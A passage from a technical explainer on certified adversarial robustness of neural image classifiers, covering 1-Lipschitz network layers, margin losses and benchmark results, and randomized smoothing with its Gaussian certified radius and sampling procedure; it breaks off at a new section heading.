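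A network can resist attacks even though no verifier can certify it, and this failure is the easiest to overlook. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* shows it developing on TinyImageNet as α falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack keep rising, but certified accuracy rises at first and then drops sharply. A builder who tracks only the first two measures would therefore choose one of the worst settings.

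Checking certified accuracy with a fast verifier during training catches extreme cases, but it can rank good networks wrongly. Kaulen and colleagues compared how CROWN ranked the networks on each front with their ranking after complete verification. The rankings were identical for IBP at 8/255, but their rank correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. For networks of the second kind, it is safer to run the complete verifier on a sample of images before choosing between settings.

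## Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The most accurate networks in the previous section depend on a complete verifier, which may take minutes per image. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs no verifier, because its margin gives a certified radius after a single forward pass. The difficult part is building and training such a network.

### From a margin to a radius

A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. Both norms are ℓ2.

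Suppose f computes the logits and the network predicts class y at x. For another class k, the difference f_y − f_k is the product of the logit vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. That second vector has length √2. An input change of size r moves the logit vector by at most Lr, so it changes the difference by at most √2 · L · r. The margin M(x) is the smallest of these differences, and no class can catch up with y until r reaches

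certified radius = M(x) / (√2 · L).

In the first section's example, the logits were 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and −2.0 for truck, which gives a margin of 0.3. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is 0.3/1.414 ≈ 0.212. The prediction is therefore certified at 36/255 (about 0.141) but not at 72/255 (about 0.282), which would require a margin of 0.4. A cruder bound, which allows the top logit to fall by Lr while its rival rises by Lr, gives a radius of 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius is also sound, but it is smaller than necessary because the logit vector moves at most Lr, so two logits cannot both change by Lr.

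A margin can't be used to judge robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Multiplying every logit by ten raises a margin of 0.3 to 3 and a constant of 1 to 10, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

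### Why the product of layer constants is loose

If one function stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The product of the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound on the network's constant, so certificates based on it are sound. A ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can lengthen a vector.

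For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged and have constant 1. Ten such pairs give a bound of 4¹⁰, more than a million. The product is calculated as if each layer received its input in the direction that it stretches most. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*.

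A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, and it then preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact for a stack of such layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) extends this to rectangular matrices. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must shorten some vectors, but if WWᵀ = I it never lengthens one. Most work in the field therefore builds networks from 1-Lipschitz layers that are orthogonal or nearly orthogonal.

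### Penalising departures from orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty is the same as one step of a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. The step replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

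During training, however, each update for the classification loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few correction steps between updates. The layers end up with Lipschitz constants near 1, which is not enough for a proof, because thirty layers with a constant of 1.01 each have a product of 1.35. The builder therefore has to bound the layers' constants after training and certify with those bounds.

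GloRo (Leino et al.) also leaves the weights unconstrained. It estimates each layer's spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it, and uses the product of the estimates in the loss. A few iterations per training step are enough, because a rough estimate during training cannot invalidate a later certificate. The final constant needs more care, because the power method approaches the true norm from below, so stopping too early gives an estimate that is too small.

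GloRo training also makes the product bound much tighter. Leino and colleagues compared the bound with a lower bound on the network's true Lipschitz constant, which they found by searching for pairs of inputs whose outputs are far apart relative to the distance between the inputs. The lower bound reached 83% of the product bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on TinyImageNet. A perfect estimate of the constant would have raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to at most 64%.

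### Layers that cannot exceed a constant of 1

Reparameterisation guarantees that a layer's weight matrix has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Training updates an unconstrained matrix θ by ordinary gradient descent, and the layer applies W = Φ(θ), where the map Φ produces a matrix that meets the bound for every θ. After training, the software can usually compute W once and store it.

The Cayley transform is one such map. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. It then sets

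W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are zero or purely imaginary, so −1 is never among them. Transposing W changes the sign of A and reverses the order of the factors, so Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Therefore

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

since I + A and I − A can change places. For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Luo and colleagues point out that the transform misses every orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. One of these is the matrix that swaps two values.

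Convolutional layers slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image, and making the kernel orthogonal does not make the layer orthogonal. A Fourier transform solves this by turning a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. The software applies the Cayley transform to each of these matrices and transforms the result back. Each layer therefore needs two Fourier transforms, including at run time.

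Other layers differ mainly in how they avoid the matrix inverse or reduce the computation it requires. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduces AOL, a layer that only rescales the columns of θ. Its weight matrix is W = θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and its i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. When the columns of θ are perpendicular, W is exactly orthogonal because D contains their squared lengths. Otherwise, some entries of D are larger than the squared lengths, and the layer shrinks some inputs more than necessary. Prach and Lampert report that training brings the matrices close to orthogonality.

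SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) uses the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. The software keeps only the first few terms and recomputes the series for each input, so one layer requires several convolutions at run time. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work that found the missing terms can leave the layer's Lipschitz constant above 1.

Their own layer, BRO (block reflector orthogonal), needs no series. It uses

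W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a matrix with fewer columns than rows. This W is a reflection. It reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, −1), W swaps two values, which the Cayley transform cannot do. But W is always symmetric, so a single BRO layer cannot produce the 53-degree rotation, although two in a row can. The matrix to be inverted is small when V has few columns, which saves time and memory.

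SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), includes the activation in the layer:

x − 2θD⁻¹ · ReLU(θᵀx + b),

with the same D as in AOL. The first x is a residual connection, which passes the input on unchanged alongside the correction. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these layers in one tested library for PyTorch, a common framework for training networks.

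### Training on the set of orthogonal matrices

All these maps add computation to every training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead trains the orthogonal matrix W directly. An ordinary gradient step would move W out of the set of orthogonal matrices, so the optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points out of the set. The remainder corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix. The optimiser then multiplies W by the exponential of a small multiple of that matrix, which amounts to a small rotation.

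Since each step is small, a few terms of the exponential series are enough. When the step's norm is below 0.05, the optimiser uses I + A + A²/2, and the first omitted term is at most about 0.00002. The errors still accumulate, so after each epoch the optimiser replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

According to Brau and colleagues, no similar method exists for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and moves information across the image by shifting values between neighboring pixels. At each pixel, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels (the values stored for that pixel). The network then shifts a sixteenth of the channels one pixel up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left, and a sixteenth right, with wrap-around at the edges. Shifting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. On CIFAR-10,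 a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 85.0% clean accuracy with these shifts, 62.2% without any, and 79.0% when it shifted every channel.

To justify the design, Hu and colleagues claim that a wrap-around convolution on one channel preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The claim is true for kernels less than half as wide as the image, which covers the usual 3 by 3 kernels, but false for kernels as wide as the image. For example, on a ring of four values, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length.

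### Activations that preserve length

A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it can reduce it by setting negative values to zero. Later layers in an ordinary network can compensate by amplifying the remaining differences, but those in a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so the lost distance is never recovered and the margins shrink.

The previous section's network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is an example of this effect. Its first layer maps x to (x, −x) and its last layer adds the two ReLU outputs, so each layer has a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 makes the network compute |x|/2, which halves every margin based on its output.

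The MaxMin activation, also called MinMax, takes its inputs in pairs and returns the larger value followed by the smaller one. It only reorders its inputs, so it preserves their Euclidean norm. With MaxMin between them, two linear layers of norm 1 can compute |x| exactly. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. GroupSort generalises MaxMin by sorting larger groups.

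LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove that taking the absolute value of half of the channels is equivalent to MaxMin, apart from a rotation before and after. They got the best results with three quarters of the channels, but the gain over MaxMin on CIFAR-10 was only about half a percentage point.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

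In principle, a two-class classifier can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy or certified radius. For any decision boundary, let d(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, its sign gives the same labels, and its absolute value is the largest radius that can be correctly certified at x.

Leino and colleagues use a similar construction to answer a common objection to global constants, which is that a network's constant over its whole input space may be much larger than its local constant over the ball around one input. They prove that if local constants suffice to certify a finite set of inputs, another classifier gives those inputs the same labels and can be certified on all of them with a single global constant. Their construction labels each new input like its nearest neighbour in the set,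 so the theorem does not guarantee good accuracy on new data or that training can find such a network.

Practical layers approach this ideal in theory. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved that networks with GroupSort and suitably bounded weights can approximate any Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely. That result is for the ℓ∞ norm and does not transfer directly to ℓ2. Murari and colleagues later proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The residual connection makes this possible, as in the simple SLL example that computes −|x|. Both theorems cover functions with a single output, and whether similar results hold for a vector of logits is an open question.

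In practice, these networks have had trouble fitting even their training data. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that this is generally harder for them than generalising to new data, the reverse of what is usual for neural networks.

### Attention has no finite constant

Transformers process a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers, and attention replaces every token with a weighted average of all of them. Because the weights depend on products between tokens, the slope is unbounded and no single L works for all inputs. Suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, R and −R, and the weight on each token is proportional to the exponential of its product with the first token. All three products are 0, so the weights are equal and the first output is 0. If the first token rises slightly, weight moves from −R towards R, and the output rises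 2R²/3 + 1/3 times as fast as the token, which is 67 times for R = 10 and 6,667 times for R = 100.

Attention has a bounded slope if its input tokens are bounded, but the resulting Lipschitz constant can be too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues describe variants of attention that have a finite constant. One variant computes the weights from squared distances instead of products, but its bound gets worse with sequence length. They know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

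### Networks built for the ℓ∞ norm

For ℓ∞ perturbations, a Lipschitz constant L in that norm gives a certified radius of M/(2L), but orthogonal layers no longer make the product bound exact. The ℓ∞ constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The sum-and-difference layers that made IBP's bounds loose also make the product bound loose. With both results divided by √2, each layer is orthogonal but has an ℓ∞ constant of √2. Ten of these layers in sequence return the original numbers, so their true constant is 1, but the product bound is 32. Leino and colleagues also found the product bound loose in ℓ∞ and limited their experiments to ℓ2.

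ℓ∞-distance nets avoid weighted sums altogether. Each neuron has a list of weights w and outputs ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the largest difference between an input and its weight, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than 0.1, the distance to w cannot change by more than 0.1 either, so every layer has an ℓ∞ constant of 1. For example, the inputs (0.2, 0.9) and weights (0.5, 0.5) give a distance of 0.4, and inputs that differ from these by at most 0.1 give a distance between 0.3 and 0.5.

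ℓ∞-distance neurons are hard to train because only the largest difference between an input and its weight affects the output, so the gradient reaches one weight at a time. SortNet generalises them with neurons that shift their inputs, sort the absolute values, and add them up with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting cannot increase the largest change in the values, so the Lipschitz constant is still 1, but several inputs can now affect the output.

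### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins issues correct but useless certificates, so the loss has to reward margins of the right size. To certify an image at ε, the true class needs a margin of at least √2 · L · ε, which is 0.2 for a 1-Lipschitz network and ε = 36/255. The hinge loss penalises only the shortfall:

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M).

At that radius, it is 0 for a margin of 0.3 and 0.1 for a margin of 0.1.

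A smoother alternative subtracts an offset m from the true class's logit, divides all logits by a temperature t, computes the cross-entropy, and multiplies the result by t. With two classes, this gives

t · ln(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

With m = 0.2 and t = 1, the loss is 0.64 for a margin of 0.3 and 0.74 for a margin of 0.1, so it hardly distinguishes an image that has a certificate from one that doesn't. At t = 0.05, the two losses are 0.006 and 0.106, close to the hinge loss. A higher temperature keeps increasing margins after they pass the target, which Brau and colleagues note helps certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

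GloRo makes certification part of the classification task. It adds an extra class, ⊥, whose logit is the runner-up's logit plus √2 · L · ε. If ⊥ scores highest, the network abstains. In the cat example, the logit of ⊥ at ε = 36/255 is 3.8 + 0.2 = 4.0, which is below 4.1, so the network predicts "cat". At ε = 72/255 the logit is 4.2, so the network abstains. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, training lowers the loss by making the network's predictions both correct and certified.

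Leino and colleagues call a classifier with this extra class ε-globally robust if, for every pair of inputs at most ε apart, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. This property can hold over the whole input space, unlike local robustness, because the classifier abstains on a band of inputs between the classes. Their midpoint argument from the second section shows that a GloRo network with its check set to ε/2 is globally robust at ε. Such a network certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in under half a second. However, the published code had flaws that could produce false certificates.

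Later losses enforce margins more selectively. EMMA adjusts the offsets for each image so that the network must keep a margin mainly against close competing classes. Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore multiplies the offset cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the true class after the offset. With β = 2, for example, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with p = 0.5 keeps 25%, so training concentrates on the second.

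On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, logit annealing raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with plain cross-entropy to 0.284. A competing loss that rewards large margins without limit reached 0.275 and spread the radii more widely. The effect of logit annealing varies with the radius and the data. It lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5% for Lai and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network, but raised it from 17.5% to 19.6% for their ImageNet network.

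### Better layers or bigger networks

In 2024, Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of the main 1-Lipschitz layers. Brau and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that residual connections help, but decline to rank the layers, because the best choice depends on the radius and the available memory and compute.

Lai and colleagues later put seven kinds of layer into the same architecture and trained each version with the same loss and additional images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO scored highest, but layers with a simple penalty on their Lipschitz constants reached 78.1%. Memory limits also affected the result. The lowest-scoring version had room for only two of the main layers and the Cayley version for six, while the BRO and penalised versions had twelve.

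Differences between complete systems are larger. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 for systems trained without additional images. LiResNet is a residual network with penalised Lipschitz constants, and BRONet combines BRO layers with logit annealing.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
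| SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, so a builder who needs a large radius could reasonably prefer it to newer networks. The larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a large network fits a small training set so closely that it becomes less robust on new images. Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks were limited by the opposite problem, underfitting.

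ImageNet has far more training images, so it can support larger networks. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has about one or two billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images added | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
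| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy gains of 8 percentage points at radius 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The larger gain is over a LiResNet with about a fortieth of the parameters, so it is unclear how much comes from the new design and how much from size. BRONet trained with generated images has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the largest LipNeXt. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 is within half a point of that LipNeXt's, but its clean accuracy is nearly five points lower.

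LipNeXt makes it practical to train networks of this size. An epoch on ImageNet took 17.8 minutes for the network with two billion parameters, adjusted to a single machine with eight H100 processors, and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt can be trained with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

Hu and colleagues also varied the network's width and depth, using 400 of the ImageNet classes. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies the parameters by about 16, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth helped less: certified accuracy was 22.4% with 8 layers, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

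### More training images

Generated images have helped more than the choice of layer. Researchers train an image generator on the original data and add its output to the training set. For LiResNet on CIFAR-10, four million such images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1% and clean accuracy from 81.0% to 87.0%. Generated images also reduce robust overfitting. With them, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, ahead of a version half its size at every radius tested.

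The returns diminish, though. Brau and colleagues cite experiments by Altstidl and colleagues (2024) in which certified accuracy kept rising with the number of generated images. They also report that Prach and Lampert (2025) found a logarithmic relationship on CIFAR-10, where each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, LiResNet would have gained over 30 percentage points when its training set grew from 50,000 real images to about four million images in total, which is more than six doublings, but it gained about eight. Generated images may be worth less than real ones, or the gain per doubling may shrink as the training set grows.

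## Randomized smoothing: certifying by sampling

Lipschitz networks can be certified quickly because every layer is restricted. Randomized smoothing works without restricting the network, but each certificate takes thousands of runs because the method relies on a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any program that returns a label. The noise η shifts every input value independently by a Gaussian amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give a noisy copy of x:

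g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + η) = c ).

This probability is the vote share of c. If f labels 80% of all noisy copies "cat" and 20% "dog", g(x) is "cat". A small change to x moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares change gradually even where the label from f flips. A certificate requires a bound on how fast the vote shares can change.

### A bound from differential privacy

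The first such bound came from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without revealing any single record. A randomised computation M satisfies its definition if, for any two neighbouring databases D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^γ · P( M(D′) ∈ S ) + ζ,

where small values of γ and ζ mean strong privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Noise that hides a small change to a database also hides a small change to an image.

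The argument is simplest for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Laplace noise satisfies the definition with ζ = 0 and γ = √2 · r/σ for changes whose ℓ1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) is at most r. Such a change can divide the top class's vote share by at most e^γ and multiply a rival's by at most e^γ, so the top class stays ahead if its share is more than e^(2γ) times the rival's. If the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, γ must be less than ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which gives an ℓ1 radius of about 0.25 when σ = 0.5.

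The same bound holds for any computation on the noisy data, however complicated. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore certify Google's Inception network on ImageNet by placing a small noisy network in front of it, without changing Inception's structure. Inception was far larger than any network earlier methods had handled.

Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 certificates in the same way, but it needs a positive ζ and the certified radius is loose. For the same shares and σ = 0.5, the best choice of γ and ζ in their condition gives a radius of about 0.12.

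### The radius for Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact answer. Suppose that class A has a vote share of at least p_A at x and every other class has a share of at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler radius is also valid:

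R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, this gives 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42, more than three times the radius from differential privacy.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. The base classifier labels some region of the input space A, and this region contains at least a share p_A of the first cloud. The proof finds the smallest share of the second cloud that such a region can contain. At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

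exp( ( δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2 ) / σ² ).

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction. The worst region for class A should therefore consist of the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space H with a flat edge at right angles to δ. For H to contain a share p_A of the first cloud, the edge must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

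H has the smallest share of the second cloud of any region with at least its share of the first. Let S be another such region, and let t be the ratio at the edge of H. Points in S but not in H have ratios above t, and points in H but not in S have ratios of at most t. The first set contains at least as much of the first cloud as the second set does, so it also contains at least as much of the second cloud. S therefore has at least as large a share of the second cloud as H. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933 to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

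Moving the centre by ‖δ‖ towards the edge reduces the share of H to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, the edge is 0.42 from x. A perturbation of length 0.3 leaves it 0.12 away, and class A keeps at least 60% of the votes. With more than two classes, the same argument limits a rival's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the two expressions meet at the radius R.

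The theorem can also be read as a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues cite later proofs that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share, as a function of x, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Smoothing thus gives any classifier a score with a known Lipschitz constant, and dividing the score by that constant gives the radius, much as in a 1-Lipschitz network.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ matters most for large majorities. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that the untransformed vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. This bound can be halved, because the vote share changes fastest at the edge of a half-space, where its slope is about 0.4/σ. But even with the halved bound, a vote share of 0.99 gives a radius of only 1.2σ, compared with 2.3σ from the theorem.

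### Exact for some classifiers, loose for others

The radius is tight, meaning that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger one. For every perturbation longer than R, the half-spaces in the proof define a base classifier that has these vote shares at x but whose smoothed label changes under that perturbation. The perturbations that the vote shares can certify therefore form an ℓ2 ball.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the theorem gives the true distance to the decision boundary. Smoothing does not change such a classifier, because a Gaussian centred on an input has more than half its mass on that input's side of a straight boundary.

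For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct an example with a single input value and σ = 1. Suppose f returns class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. Class B gets 46% of the votes at x = 0 and fewer at every other point, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and is robust at any radius. The theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1 at x = 0, because it uses A's 54% vote share but not the location of the inputs that f assigns to B.

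### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the system has to estimate them. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x, such as 100, and take the most common label as the candidate class.
2. Run f on a large number n of fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
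3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's vote share, which exceeds the true share with probability at most α. A common choice for α is 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies to avoid bias. The class that wins the first sample may owe its lead partly to luck, and reusing those votes would include that luck in the estimate. If the first step picks the wrong class, the bound will almost always be below one half and the system will abstain.

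The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A, which is the smallest value at which a count at least this high would still have a probability above α. The procedure replaces p_B with 1 minus this bound. This makes the certified radius smaller than necessary when several classes split the remaining votes, but Cohen and colleagues observed that the runner-up usually receives most of them.

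The table gives the certified radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 80% of the votes agree | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.41 | 1.91 |
| No limit | 0.42 | No limit |

At an 80% share, most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand copies. When the vote is unanimous, additional copies continue to increase the certified radius, because even 100,000 unanimous votes cannot rule out that a small fraction of copies would be classified differently. The lower bound on the share is then α^(1/n), or about 0.99993 for 100,000 votes, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

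Because of this limit, certified accuracy falls suddenly to zero as the radius grows. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the network of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. A summary table in their paper lists 19% at radius 2 for σ = 0.5, but no radius above 1.91 can be certified at that noise level, and their full results list the 19% under σ = 1.

On a graphics card from 2018, the procedure took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a radius takes far less computation, because the system only has to establish which class is most common. It compares the counts of the top two labels and abstains if the difference could easily be due to chance. When only two classes receive votes and α = 0.001, 67 votes out of 100 are enough to return a label. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 copies took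 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to g. A system that computes a certificate by smoothing but acts on the label f gives the clean image has no guarantee, because that label may differ from the majority vote and may change under a tiny perturbation.

The certificate also describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. At a perturbed input inside the certified radius, g has the same label, but the running system has to find that label by sampling and may abstain, which an attacker can exploit. In the example with an 80% share, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the share to 60%. A prediction from 100 copies would then abstain more than 90% of the time, although the perturbation is well inside the certified radius of 0.41.

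The error probability α applies separately to each input. In a million runs of the procedure at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates can be up to 1,000. The fraction of issued certificates that are false can be much larger than α. If g is robust at the required radius on only 1,000 of the million inputs, the procedure could certify those correctly and also issue about 1,000 false certificates for the others, so about half of all the certificates would be false.

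Most errors of this kind are small. With 100,000 copies and a true share of 0.8, the probability of overstating the radius by more than 0.01 is less than one in a trillion. The smoothed classifier g may still be robust within an overstated radius, because the theorem often underestimates g's robustness.

A builder who needs every certificate in a set to be correct can divide the allowed error probability among them, which is called the Bonferroni correction. To keep the probability of any error in a million certificates below 0.001, each one needs α = 10⁻⁹. This reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies, the radius at an 80% share falls from 0.414 to 0.407, and the limit for unanimous votes falls from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. About three times as many copies would restore the 3.8σ limit. The correction has to count every attempt, including repeated runs on the same input. If a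 system retries a failed certification up to ten times at α = 0.001, the probability of a false certificate can approach 1%.

Certified accuracy on a test set requires a different correction, since a few false certificates matter less there than their total number. Cohen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the true figure. If the procedure certifies a share Y of m test images with the correct label, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

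( Y − α − √( 2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m ) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ) / (1 − α).

With α = ρ = 0.001, a measured certified accuracy of 61% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images guarantees at least 60.8%, and 49% on 500 ImageNet images guarantees at least 48.0%. The formula accounts for errors in the certificates but not for the choice of test images, which is a larger source of uncertainty with only 500 images.

The theorem assumes the same σ everywhere in the ball, so a system that adapts the noise level to each input could lose its guarantee if a perturbation changed the level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed network to choose σ and another to choose the label, and certifies both choices. The final guarantee depends on both certificates, so its radius is the smaller of the two radii and its error probability is at most the sum of the two error probabilities, even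 if both certificates use the same noise. The second network adds about 60% to the computation at run time.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

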